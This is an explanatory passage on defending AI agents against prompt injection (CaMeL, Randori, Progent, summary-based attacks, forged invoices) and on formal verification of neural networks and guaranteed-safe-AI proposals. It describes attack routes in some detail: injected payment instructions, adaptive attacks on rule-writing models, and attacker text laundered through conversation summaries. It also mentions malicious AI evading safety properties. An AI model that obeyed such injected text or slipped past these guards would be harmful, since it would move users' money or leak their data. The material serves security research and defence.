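Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda. They used only the 16 banking tasks, combined each with nine attacks, and ran everything three times:

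| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 38% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no exceptions allowed | MiMo-v2.5 | 54% | 0 of 432 |

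With so few tasks, the margins of error on the completion rates are around 20 percentage points or more in each direction. Many of the CaMeL runs also failed to finish, and the team was comparing its own agent with a rival. Still, with both models, CaMeL completed far fewer tasks when its policies were on.

Almost no attack succeeded against CaMeL even with the policies off. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attacker needs a tool that the planner would never use for that task. For example, a planted instruction to send money fails when the customer asked only for a summary of her spending. Most of the benchmark therefore tests the separation between planner and reader, and does little to test the labels.

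### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed, whereas a real thief can study the defence before choosing an attack. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study that tested adaptive attackers against twelve earlier defences that try to make the model resist injections or to detect them. Most of these defences had reportedly stopped almost all attacks, but the adaptive attackers got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

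CaMeL and FIDES have not had a comparable independent test. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, ran a small one on Progent, a related defence. In Progent, a language model writes rules for the current request, and an ordinary program checks each tool call against them. The researchers used a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, and eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. Their adaptive attack tried to make the rule-writing model allow the harmful call.

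| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45% | 27% | 26% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, perhaps because its milder wording was also less likely to persuade the agent. The team tried only one such attack, wrote it by hand, and didn't submit the work to peer review. The result is encouraging for checks outside the model, but it's weak evidence that they would stop a determined attacker. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The drop in completed tasks came entirely from Slack and office work, and banking had none under the standard attack.

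### When the email has to decide

The main objection to all these systems is that many useful tasks depend on untrusted data. Only the electrician knows what he charged, and the customer wants the agent to act on his bill. Strict noninterference would require the agent to make the same payment whatever amount was on the bill, so there would be no point in reading it. Garby and colleagues cite another defence, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Its developers concluded that many of the tasks needed information flows that no secure policy would allow.

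Tracking each argument separately reduces the conflict, because the amount can come from the bill while the account comes from somewhere safer. PACE, a system built by Li and colleagues, checks the origin of each argument just before a call. They report that it completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an agent without a defence. However, the version they tested gives a weaker guarantee than the version covered by their proofs, because it can restore some calls that the origin check has blocked.

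Some tasks require treating an untrusted value as trusted. LLMbda has a command, `endorse`, that relabels the value. In Randori, the planner places this command when it writes the program, before it receives any untrusted data. Without the command, the share of tasks completed fell from 65% to 54% with the model MiMo-v2.5 and from 75% to 63% with Qwen3.7-plus.

A second theorem shows that making an exception by endorsing a value never releases a secret, whatever the attacker writes. No comparable guarantee covers the choice of payee, because the exception exists to let untrusted data affect that choice. The language also doesn't stop the planner from endorsing too much, so the safety of the payment depends partly on whether the planner, a learned component, endorses only what it should.

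Both successful attacks on Randori used this opening. The user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's designers had placed this case, which is the same as the forged invoice, outside their threat model. When Garby and colleagues removed `endorse`, the attack failed, but the change would also have blocked an honest payment of the same kind.

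### Asking the customer

CaMeL can also prompt the customer to confirm a payment that the policy would otherwise refuse. Narisetty and colleagues warn that frequent confirmation requests lead people to approve without looking, and that the attacker can try to deceive the person instead of the model. They suggest that future evaluations count how often each defence requests confirmation.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) also objects that noninterference rejects useful agents, and he proposes a different standard. His analysis, with machine-checked proofs in Isabelle/HOL, compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys an injected instruction. The real agent is secure if any leak it has could also occur in the imaginary one. An assistant that is supposed to share its user's free times with anyone who asks for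 a meeting meets this standard, although it fails noninterference.

In Dongol's examples, approving the use of a tool is unsafe because an injected instruction can use up the approval before the planned action does. Approving the exact message is much safer because only that message can go out, although an attacker who watches the timing may still learn a little. His proofs cover leaked secrets but not hijacked actions such as the $400 payment. By the same reasoning, though, the customer should probably approve "$400 to account 1111" rather than "one payment".

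Dongol also proved that an agent is secure by his standard if, before the agent reads anything untrusted, its monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. The result holds whatever the email contains, provided that each injection calls for a single action and that the secrets don't affect whether the model follows it. This protection is too strict for the invoice, because the agent couldn't pay the bill after reading it.

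### Forged bills and forged requests

Confirmation works only if the customer can recognise the right account number, and she has nothing to compare it with when the bill comes from a new electrician. A cleverer model wouldn't help much, because a checker that sees only text can distinguish forged records from genuine ones only as far as their texts differ, as Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) proved in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. If forged bills look exactly like genuine ones, a checker that accepts 95% of the genuine bills also accepts 95% of the forged ones.

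Even an account number that the customer typed isn't always safe, because in long conversations agents replace earlier messages with a summary that a model writes. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 such summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and every one replaced the user's message. A system like Progent, which derives its rules from the user's request, may then treat an attacker's text as the user's own.

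In a test to measure the effect, agents received a notice with a different account number, written as ordinary data. The user then asked to pay the rent to a payee she had already named. When a model wrote the payment rules from the summary, the rules allowed a payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases, or 59% with a different rule-writing model. The rules never allowed that payment when the model wrote them from the user's own words.

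Their remedy is to authenticate each of the user's messages when it arrives and give the rule-writing model exact copies, while the agent keeps reading the summary. No attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked runs with this remedy in place. This protection doesn't help with a payee the customer has never named. For the new electrician's first bill, the system would have to authenticate the sender, for example by checking his signature on the bill, or the customer could phone him on a number that didn't come from the email.

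## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a neural network

The checks around AI agents hold whatever the model does, because ordinary programs carry them out. Researchers can also prove properties of a learned component itself, if it is small enough and they can describe its task in numbers. The best-known example is a set of 45 neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

The networks are an early prototype for ACAS Xu, the unmanned version of a new collision-avoidance system. Its designers first used a lookup table that lists the best manoeuvre for each combination of sensor readings. The table is more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware, whereas the networks approximate it in less than 3 megabytes. But nobody can look up a network's advice in its weights as they can in the table. Earlier versions of the system were tested in 1.5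 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues argue in *Reluplex* (2017) that such testing can't rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

### One property, five inequalities

Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values).

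One of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder coming head-on. For every input in this region:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- the intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying almost directly towards the aircraft
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second
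- the intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second

the output must satisfy this condition: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks to which it applies, but it is a modest guarantee. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, which moves the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. A network that satisfies the property may therefore still warn too late, although one that violated it would be badly wrong. Katz and colleagues did not prove that following the advice prevents collisions, and left that to later work.

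### A network with two neurons

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the products, and applies a function to the result. In ACAS Xu this function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Take a network with one input x, two neurons and one output y:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
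- h₂ = ReLU(−x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y ≤ 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1.

The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. If x lies between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method can't prove the property, although it is true. The bound is too loose because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, when both depend on x. They can't both be 1, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, calls such errors "stupid mistakes", but adds that methods of this kind work well in practice.

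Splitting into cases recovers the lost information:

- If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x ≤ 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x ≤ 1.

In both cases y is below 1.5, which proves the property. Each case is easy to check because every ReLU is linear within it. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

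A compromise is to bound each ReLU by a straight line instead of an interval. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, so a tool may still have to split some ReLUs.

### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues built their tool, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex searches for a counterexample to a property. For the head-on property, that would be an input in the region that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If the search shows that no counterexample exists, the property holds.

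Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after correcting it five times. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the tool to handle the rest without further splits. The head-on property took 52,080 splits across the 42 networks.

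The table gives seven of the ten properties, with the total time for the networks on which Reluplex finished:

| Situation | Required advice | Networks | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distant, much slower intruder | score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Distant, much slower intruder | "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
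| Intruder head-on | not "clear" | 42 | proved | 7.8 hours |
| Slower intruder ahead, flying away | not "clear" | 42 | proved | 3.5 hours |
| Nearby intruder from the left | strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation | no strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "clear" or weak left | 1 | false | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved the other three properties, each for one network, in between 5.5 and 50 hours.

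The two false properties failed for different reasons. The last one in the table exposed a real fault, an input for which the network's advice differed from the lookup table, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. They decided that the behaviour behind the 35 failures in the second row was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may give "clear" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The specification was therefore wrong, even though experts had written it and it involved only five inputs.

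Katz and colleagues also proved that no method is likely to be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Their proof translates a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of n clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute

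1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values for all the clauses, and the sum is n only if every clause is satisfied. (An extra part of the network deals with inputs between 0 and 1.) A tool that could quickly decide whether any network's output can reach a given value could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible. The result concerns the worst case, and real networks can be much easier.

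### What verifiers can do in 2026

Developers of such tools have compared them every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It runs on graphics processors, bounds neurons with straight lines, and splits a problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

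ACAS Xu has become an easy test. Three tools decided all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds for each. These include the property about strong turns, on which Reluplex had run out of time.

The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on networks of different sizes. "Decided" means that it either proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Decided |
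| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the ten properties above | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | same answer for similar sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | same answer after changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Two image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | same answer after small changes | 160 of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same answer after small changes | 123 of 200 |

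A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but if the allowed input changes are small, most of its ReLUs stay in the same case throughout the region and need no splitting. It also helps if few inputs can vary. In another test, the networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN decided 20 of 21 problems.

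Most of the image problems concern robustness. A classifier is robust at an image if its answer stays the same for every change up to a given size, such as 2 brightness levels out of 255 in each colour value. Its certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and at which a tool has proved it robust. In one set of networks, Ladner and colleagues list a classifier for ten kinds of object with 84% ordinary accuracy and 66% certified accuracy for changes of up to 2 levels. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, reached 57% and 35%. These networks were specially trained to make proofs easier, which lowers their accuracy on ordinary images.

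The proofs still took a lot of computing time. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who proposed these networks as a test for the competition, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six such classifiers. It left 2,994 of them, about 5%, undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

Transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, are harder to verify. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so splitting it removes the approximation. Transformers also use smooth curves and multiply values that both depend on the input, and no finite number of splits makes these exactly straight. The competition's two vision transformers have two or three layers and use a simpler substitute for one standard component. α,β-CROWN proved only 61.5% of their problems, even though each colour value could change by at most 1 level in 255.

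One tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200 of these problems. But the test's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably get a perfect score too. Because of this, and because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tests, its result needs independent checking before anyone relies on it.

Work on verifying transformers continues with *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), which aims for more precise proofs, and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), which deals with attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different parts of their input. Language models in everyday use have billions of parameters, and none of the competition's problems comes close to verifying one.

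### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

A proof about a network usually treats weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines that add in a different order. Usually this doesn't matter, but if two pieces of advice have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one the network outputs. The proof of the transfer cap had a similar gap, between whole numbers of any size and 32-bit ones. The programmer could close that gap by rewriting one comparison, but a large network may round billions of times.

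The verifier has to round as well, because exact fractions would make it far too slow. Reluplex measured its accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the answers but doesn't guarantee they are correct.

Rounding has even made it hard to say who won the competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it broke the property to within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another presented an acceptable counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts as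 evidence against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the details of the computation can still change the result in borderline cases.

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate gave 955 such answers, mostly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. However, nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems, so the organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

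The verifier is therefore part of the trusted computing base for any guarantee about the network. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. It would then matter much less who or what wrote the verifier.

### Fraud has no input region

Faster computers and exact arithmetic would not solve the problem of stating the property to be proved. Suppose a bank uses a language model to approve transfers and wants to prove that the model can "never be persuaded to approve a fraudulent transfer". In the form used for ACAS Xu, this property would be "for every input in this region, the model refuses", and someone would have to define the region.

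Five inequalities were enough to define the region for the head-on intruder. Here the region would have to contain every message a fraudster might use to ask for money, in every language and with every possible excuse, including those nobody has thought of yet. It would also have to exclude honest requests, because otherwise only a model that refuses everything would pass.

No list of messages could do this, because a fraudulent request can be identical to an honest one. Any region that contains one also contains the other. A verifier can only relate the model's inputs to its outputs, and the sender's true identity isn't among the inputs.

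The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP come from attempts to verify text classifiers by choosing a narrower property. One of them recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers took such a question, produced variants with typing errors, replaced words and different phrasing, and converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around these lists and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A second classifier, trained on medical questions, went through the same procedure. Across both classifiers, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer is right throughout 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

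Even if a box is proved, a new way of asking the question may fall outside it, and then the proof doesn't apply. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. The model that converts sentences into numbers is itself a large neural network that nobody has verified.

The bank can still prove a different property, such as "no more than $1,000 leaves the account in a day". It doesn't need to describe fraud or prove anything about the model, because a simple program can enforce the limit.

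### A simple controller that can take over

The same approach works for machines. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, verified controller as backup. A small program switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. Shielding applies this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The shield uses a model of the program's surroundings to work out which actions could lead to a safety violation, and blocks or replaces them, often during training as well.

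Suppose a learned controller flies a drone towards a wall at 10 metres per second. The simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, and needs 10 metres to stop. It would be natural to switch when the wall is 10 metres away, but if the guard looks only ten times a second, that is too late. In the next tenth of a second the learned controller may accelerate, also at 5 metres per second squared:

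| | At the check | 0.1 seconds later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 10 m/s | 10.5 m/s |
| Distance to the wall | 10 m | 8.975 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 10 m | 11.025 m |

The drone would hit the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. The guard has to allow for the worst thing the learned controller can do before the next check. At the drone's current speed, the guard must take over if the wall is less than 1.025 + 11.025 = 12.05 metres away.

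The invariant is "the drone can still stop before the wall". If the guard leaves the learned controller in charge, the invariant will still hold at the next check, because the guard has allowed for the worst case. If the guard takes over, braking preserves the invariant. As with the transfer cap, the induction assumes nothing about where the commands come from, so the proof holds however large or badly trained the learned controller is. But it depends on how well the drone brakes. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs almost 13.8 metres to stop from 10.5 metres per second, so 12.05 metres is no longer enough.

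Hong and colleagues used a guard of this kind in software. They put rule checks around AI agents, and the fallback was to refuse the action.

### An aircraft cannot refuse

Refusing a doubtful payment is usually safe. The money stays where it is, and the customer can try again tomorrow. There are exceptions, such as a payment due today or a trade that a bank needs to offset an existing risk, but the damage from waiting is usually small and repairable.

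An aircraft has no such option, because doing nothing at 980 feet per second means flying straight on, which may be the most dangerous choice.

A guard could easily detect a violation of the head-on property in flight, without any proof about the network, by comparing the five inputs with the five inequalities and checking whether the network advised "clear of conflict". But the guard would then have to give some other advice, and the property doesn't specify which. Choosing the turn with the next-lowest score would satisfy the property even if that turn led into the intruder's path. The guard could consult the original lookup table, but the networks were designed to avoid storing its 2 gigabytes. The guard would also have to act much earlier than the property requires, because less than a second is left by the time the property applies.

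So a proof about the network is more useful for an aircraft than for a payment. It can show before take-off that the network never gives the forbidden advice in that region, so the guard would never have to find a replacement. Where no proof succeeds, the designers need a fallback that is safe from every state in which the guard might use it. This may be easy for a drone that can hover, but for two fast aircraft on converging courses, finding a safe fallback means solving the original collision-avoidance problem again.

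### When the guard is learned too

A bank may also want its guard to stop fraudulent payments below the $1,000 limit. It could add a learned fraud detector that gives each transfer a score between 0 and 1, and refuse every transfer that scores above 0.9. The bank can prove that no transfer scoring above 0.9 goes through, but that proof doesn't limit how many fraudulent transfers get a lower score, such as 0.8, and are allowed.

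Suppose the detector catches 95% of frauds in tests and wrongly stops 1% of honest payments. With 10,000 honest payments a day, it blocks about 100 of them, which employees have to sort out. A thief who sends a single fraudulent request has a 5% chance of getting through. If he can send 20 different ones, each with an independent 5% chance, at least one gets through about 64% of the time. He will then reuse the version that worked, so the 95% measured in tests no longer applies to the attacks the bank faces.

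Verification can help a little here. If the detector is a small network that reads a few dozen numbers, such as the amount and the age of the payee's account, it isn't much larger than an ACAS Xu network. The bank could try to prove that raising the amount, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the fraud score. A proof would rule out one trick, in which a thief asks for more money to look less suspicious. VNN-COMP includes similar properties for networks that estimate the size of database searches, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 problems in that group. But networks don't acquire such properties automatically. In a set of 50 problems that tested ACAS Xu networks for monotonic behaviour, four tools found a counterexample to every one.

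How the bank connects the detector to the cap matters more than how good the detector is. If a transfer must pass both, the detector can only add refusals. Even a thief who fools it completely can't take more than $1,000 a day, and the proof of the cap doesn't depend on the detector. The bank might instead let the detector lift the cap for payments that look safe, to spare honest customers a delay. The cap would then hold only as long as the detector was right, and a thief who found one kind of request that fooled it could empty the account.

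## Guaranteed safe AI: proposals to prove properties of whole AI systems

The transfer cap limits one kind of damage, which its designers had to anticipate. Some researchers hope to prove that an AI system as a whole is safe, including the effects of its actions in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave these proposals their name. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex.

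They argue that testing can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI, much as Anderson's panel argued about tiger teams. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The verifier can examine the AI itself or each of its outputs.

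The ACAS Xu proofs relate a network's inputs to its advice and include no world model. Proving that two aircraft never collide would also require a model of how the aircraft fly.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the word "guarantee" more loosely than seL4's developers do. It can mean a proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches the right bound as the computer runs longer. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof or bound that people can read and check. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where a tester can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined.

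The world model may also be wrong. If the probability of an error in it is at most ε at each step, an AI proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1 in 10,000, that is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. An ε estimated from ordinary use no longer applies if an attacker discovers where the model is wrong and steers the system there.

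### Two requirements for a payment agent

Suppose a bank wants guarantees that its payment agent transfers at most $1,000 a day and that it does not harm the customer.

| Part | "Transfers at most $1,000 a day" | "Does not harm the customer" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model | The state machine, plus assumptions about the database, the clock and other routes out of the account | Missing. It would have to cover her finances and how she reacts to what the agent writes |
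| Specification | m ≤ 1,000 | Missing. Formal definitions of harm exist, but none settles every case |
| Verifier | Induction over three cases | Proof tools exist, but they have nothing to check |

The cap has all three parts. Its proof is short enough for anyone to read, which puts it at level 10. Its specification reaches only level 3 out of 7 on a separate scale, because it covers one limited property and leaves out most of what the customer cares about.

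Harm is much harder to specify. Suppose the agent pays $900 to a roofer the customer has chosen, and her rent payment fails the next day. Whether the agent harmed her depends on what would have happened if it hadn't paid the roofer, and perhaps on how badly the roof leaked. Dalrymple and colleagues cite formal definitions of harm and causation, but concede that neither is easy to formalise in general and that people disagree about borderline cases.

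The bank could choose something easier to measure, such as "her balance never falls below $500". An agent could satisfy this rule by never paying her rent. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this problem, known as Goodhart's law. A measure that normally tracks what people want can stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

### Proof as the only path

A year earlier, in *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had argued more boldly that proof is the only path to safe control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. In their plan, powerful hardware would not operate without a proof of safety. Chips would run only certified programs, and a machine that makes DNA would accept only designs proved harmless. They extend proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with its own proof, from computers to drones, laboratories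 and factories.

The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A checker for Metamath, a system for writing formal proofs, can be written in about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI can search for the proof, because a correct checker will reject an invalid one.

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that no other path exists begins with Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently capable AI may find that way, and will use it if it is malicious.

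Any safe finite system has a proof of its safety, since one could in principle list every state the system can reach. But Tegmark and Omohundro need proofs that people can use, and the shortest one anyone can find may be far too long, since even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. They accept that a system without an explicit proof could still be safe, but say people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can fake.

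The theorem also applies to a machine only as the axioms describe it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI tools to extract what a large neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a verifier can handle. They don't expect to verify such networks directly, which would run into the limits seen with ACAS Xu and its successors. They worry that an AI may need to be an AGI to explain its own knowledge in code, in which case the method would arrive too late.

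### Critics and replies

In 2024, Andrew Dickson criticised both papers and doubted that anyone would soon supply the missing parts. A defence from within the group behind the 2024 paper, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers his objections in turn.

Dickson starts from the premise that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but their guarantee covered only the program, not the landing or even a faulty transistor in the lander's computer.

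The reply agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model needn't be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, which allows everything that could really happen and perhaps more. For example, it might predict only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. The drone's guard used the same idea by assuming a range for the braking, but a tailwind could push the real braking outside that range.

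Proponents would therefore monitor the running system and switch to a backup when the data stop matching the model. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, and calls the hope of useful overapproximations "risible". The first complaint is unfair, since every proof has assumptions and it makes sense to monitor them. But a monitor helps only if the system has a safe fallback and enough time to reach it.

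Dickson's next premise is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

The reply proposes an easier test for viruses, which is to reject a sequence if any protein the virus makes could help it enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proposal in this area would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even if the test worked, it would prove only that a virus can't infect people. A DNA sequence could still be harmful in other ways, such as by encoding a poison.

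Even a perfect model needs data about the starting state. Dickson points out that a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 million gigabytes. According to the reply, only exact predictions need complete data, and a bound needs less. This is true of the transfer cap, which needs only the fact that s = 0 at the start. For harm to the customer, however, one missing fact can change the result. If the agent has no data on when her rent is due, a cautious model has to use tomorrow as the due date, and the agent may then refuse to pay the roofer.

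Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine they are using is the one described in the proof. A customer who uses an AI over the internet can't inspect the computer running it. The reply suggests using cryptographic authentication to show which certificate belongs to a machine, but concedes that users must still trust that the hardware hasn't been altered. Tegmark and Omohundro would add sensors that erase the machine's keys if someone opens it, which would make the sensors and their makers part of the trusted computing base.

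Dickson sometimes attributes to all his opponents a certainty that only some of them claim. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that guaranteed safe AI doesn't require a failure rate of 0%, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm. That is true of the 2024 paper, but Tegmark and Omohundro did write about making sure that an AGI never lies or invents bioweapons.

### Modelling the customer

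People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving that the property holds for all of them. The transfer cap already works this way, because its proof holds for any sequence of requests.

The same approach fails for harm. If the verifier assumes the customer might do anything after reading a message, it must allow for her doing something ruinous, so it would reject every message. To approve any message, it would need a smaller set of possible actions that still included everything she might really do. Another comment, on *In response to critiques*, asks how anyone could produce such an overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

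According to the reply itself, chatbots are a poor fit because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. It recommends the approach for subjects that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. By this account, "transfers at most $1,000" is a suitable property to prove, while "does not harm the customer" is mostly unsuitable.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

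Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, funds research on these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme. Part of the money pays for a shared language and platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, a 2026 revision, moves £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to these tools, because frontier AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected. ARIA also thinks countries are less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper workflow, in which a powerful AI's outputs take effect only after verification. It now puts more emphasis on making society resilient.

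ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight new projects to test whether AI can help prove the correctness of software and hardware in real use. The projects' goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Teams can apply for further funding through an open call. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and expects to fund only a few.

This brings the programme closer to what its critics recommend. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety.

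### Proving limits on data leaving a network

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose a narrower use of proof: preventing specific dangerous actions, such as an AI copying data out of a network without authorisation. This doesn't require a definition of harm. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research which work on AI security mattered most. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance, and detailed permissions for AI agents ranked third.

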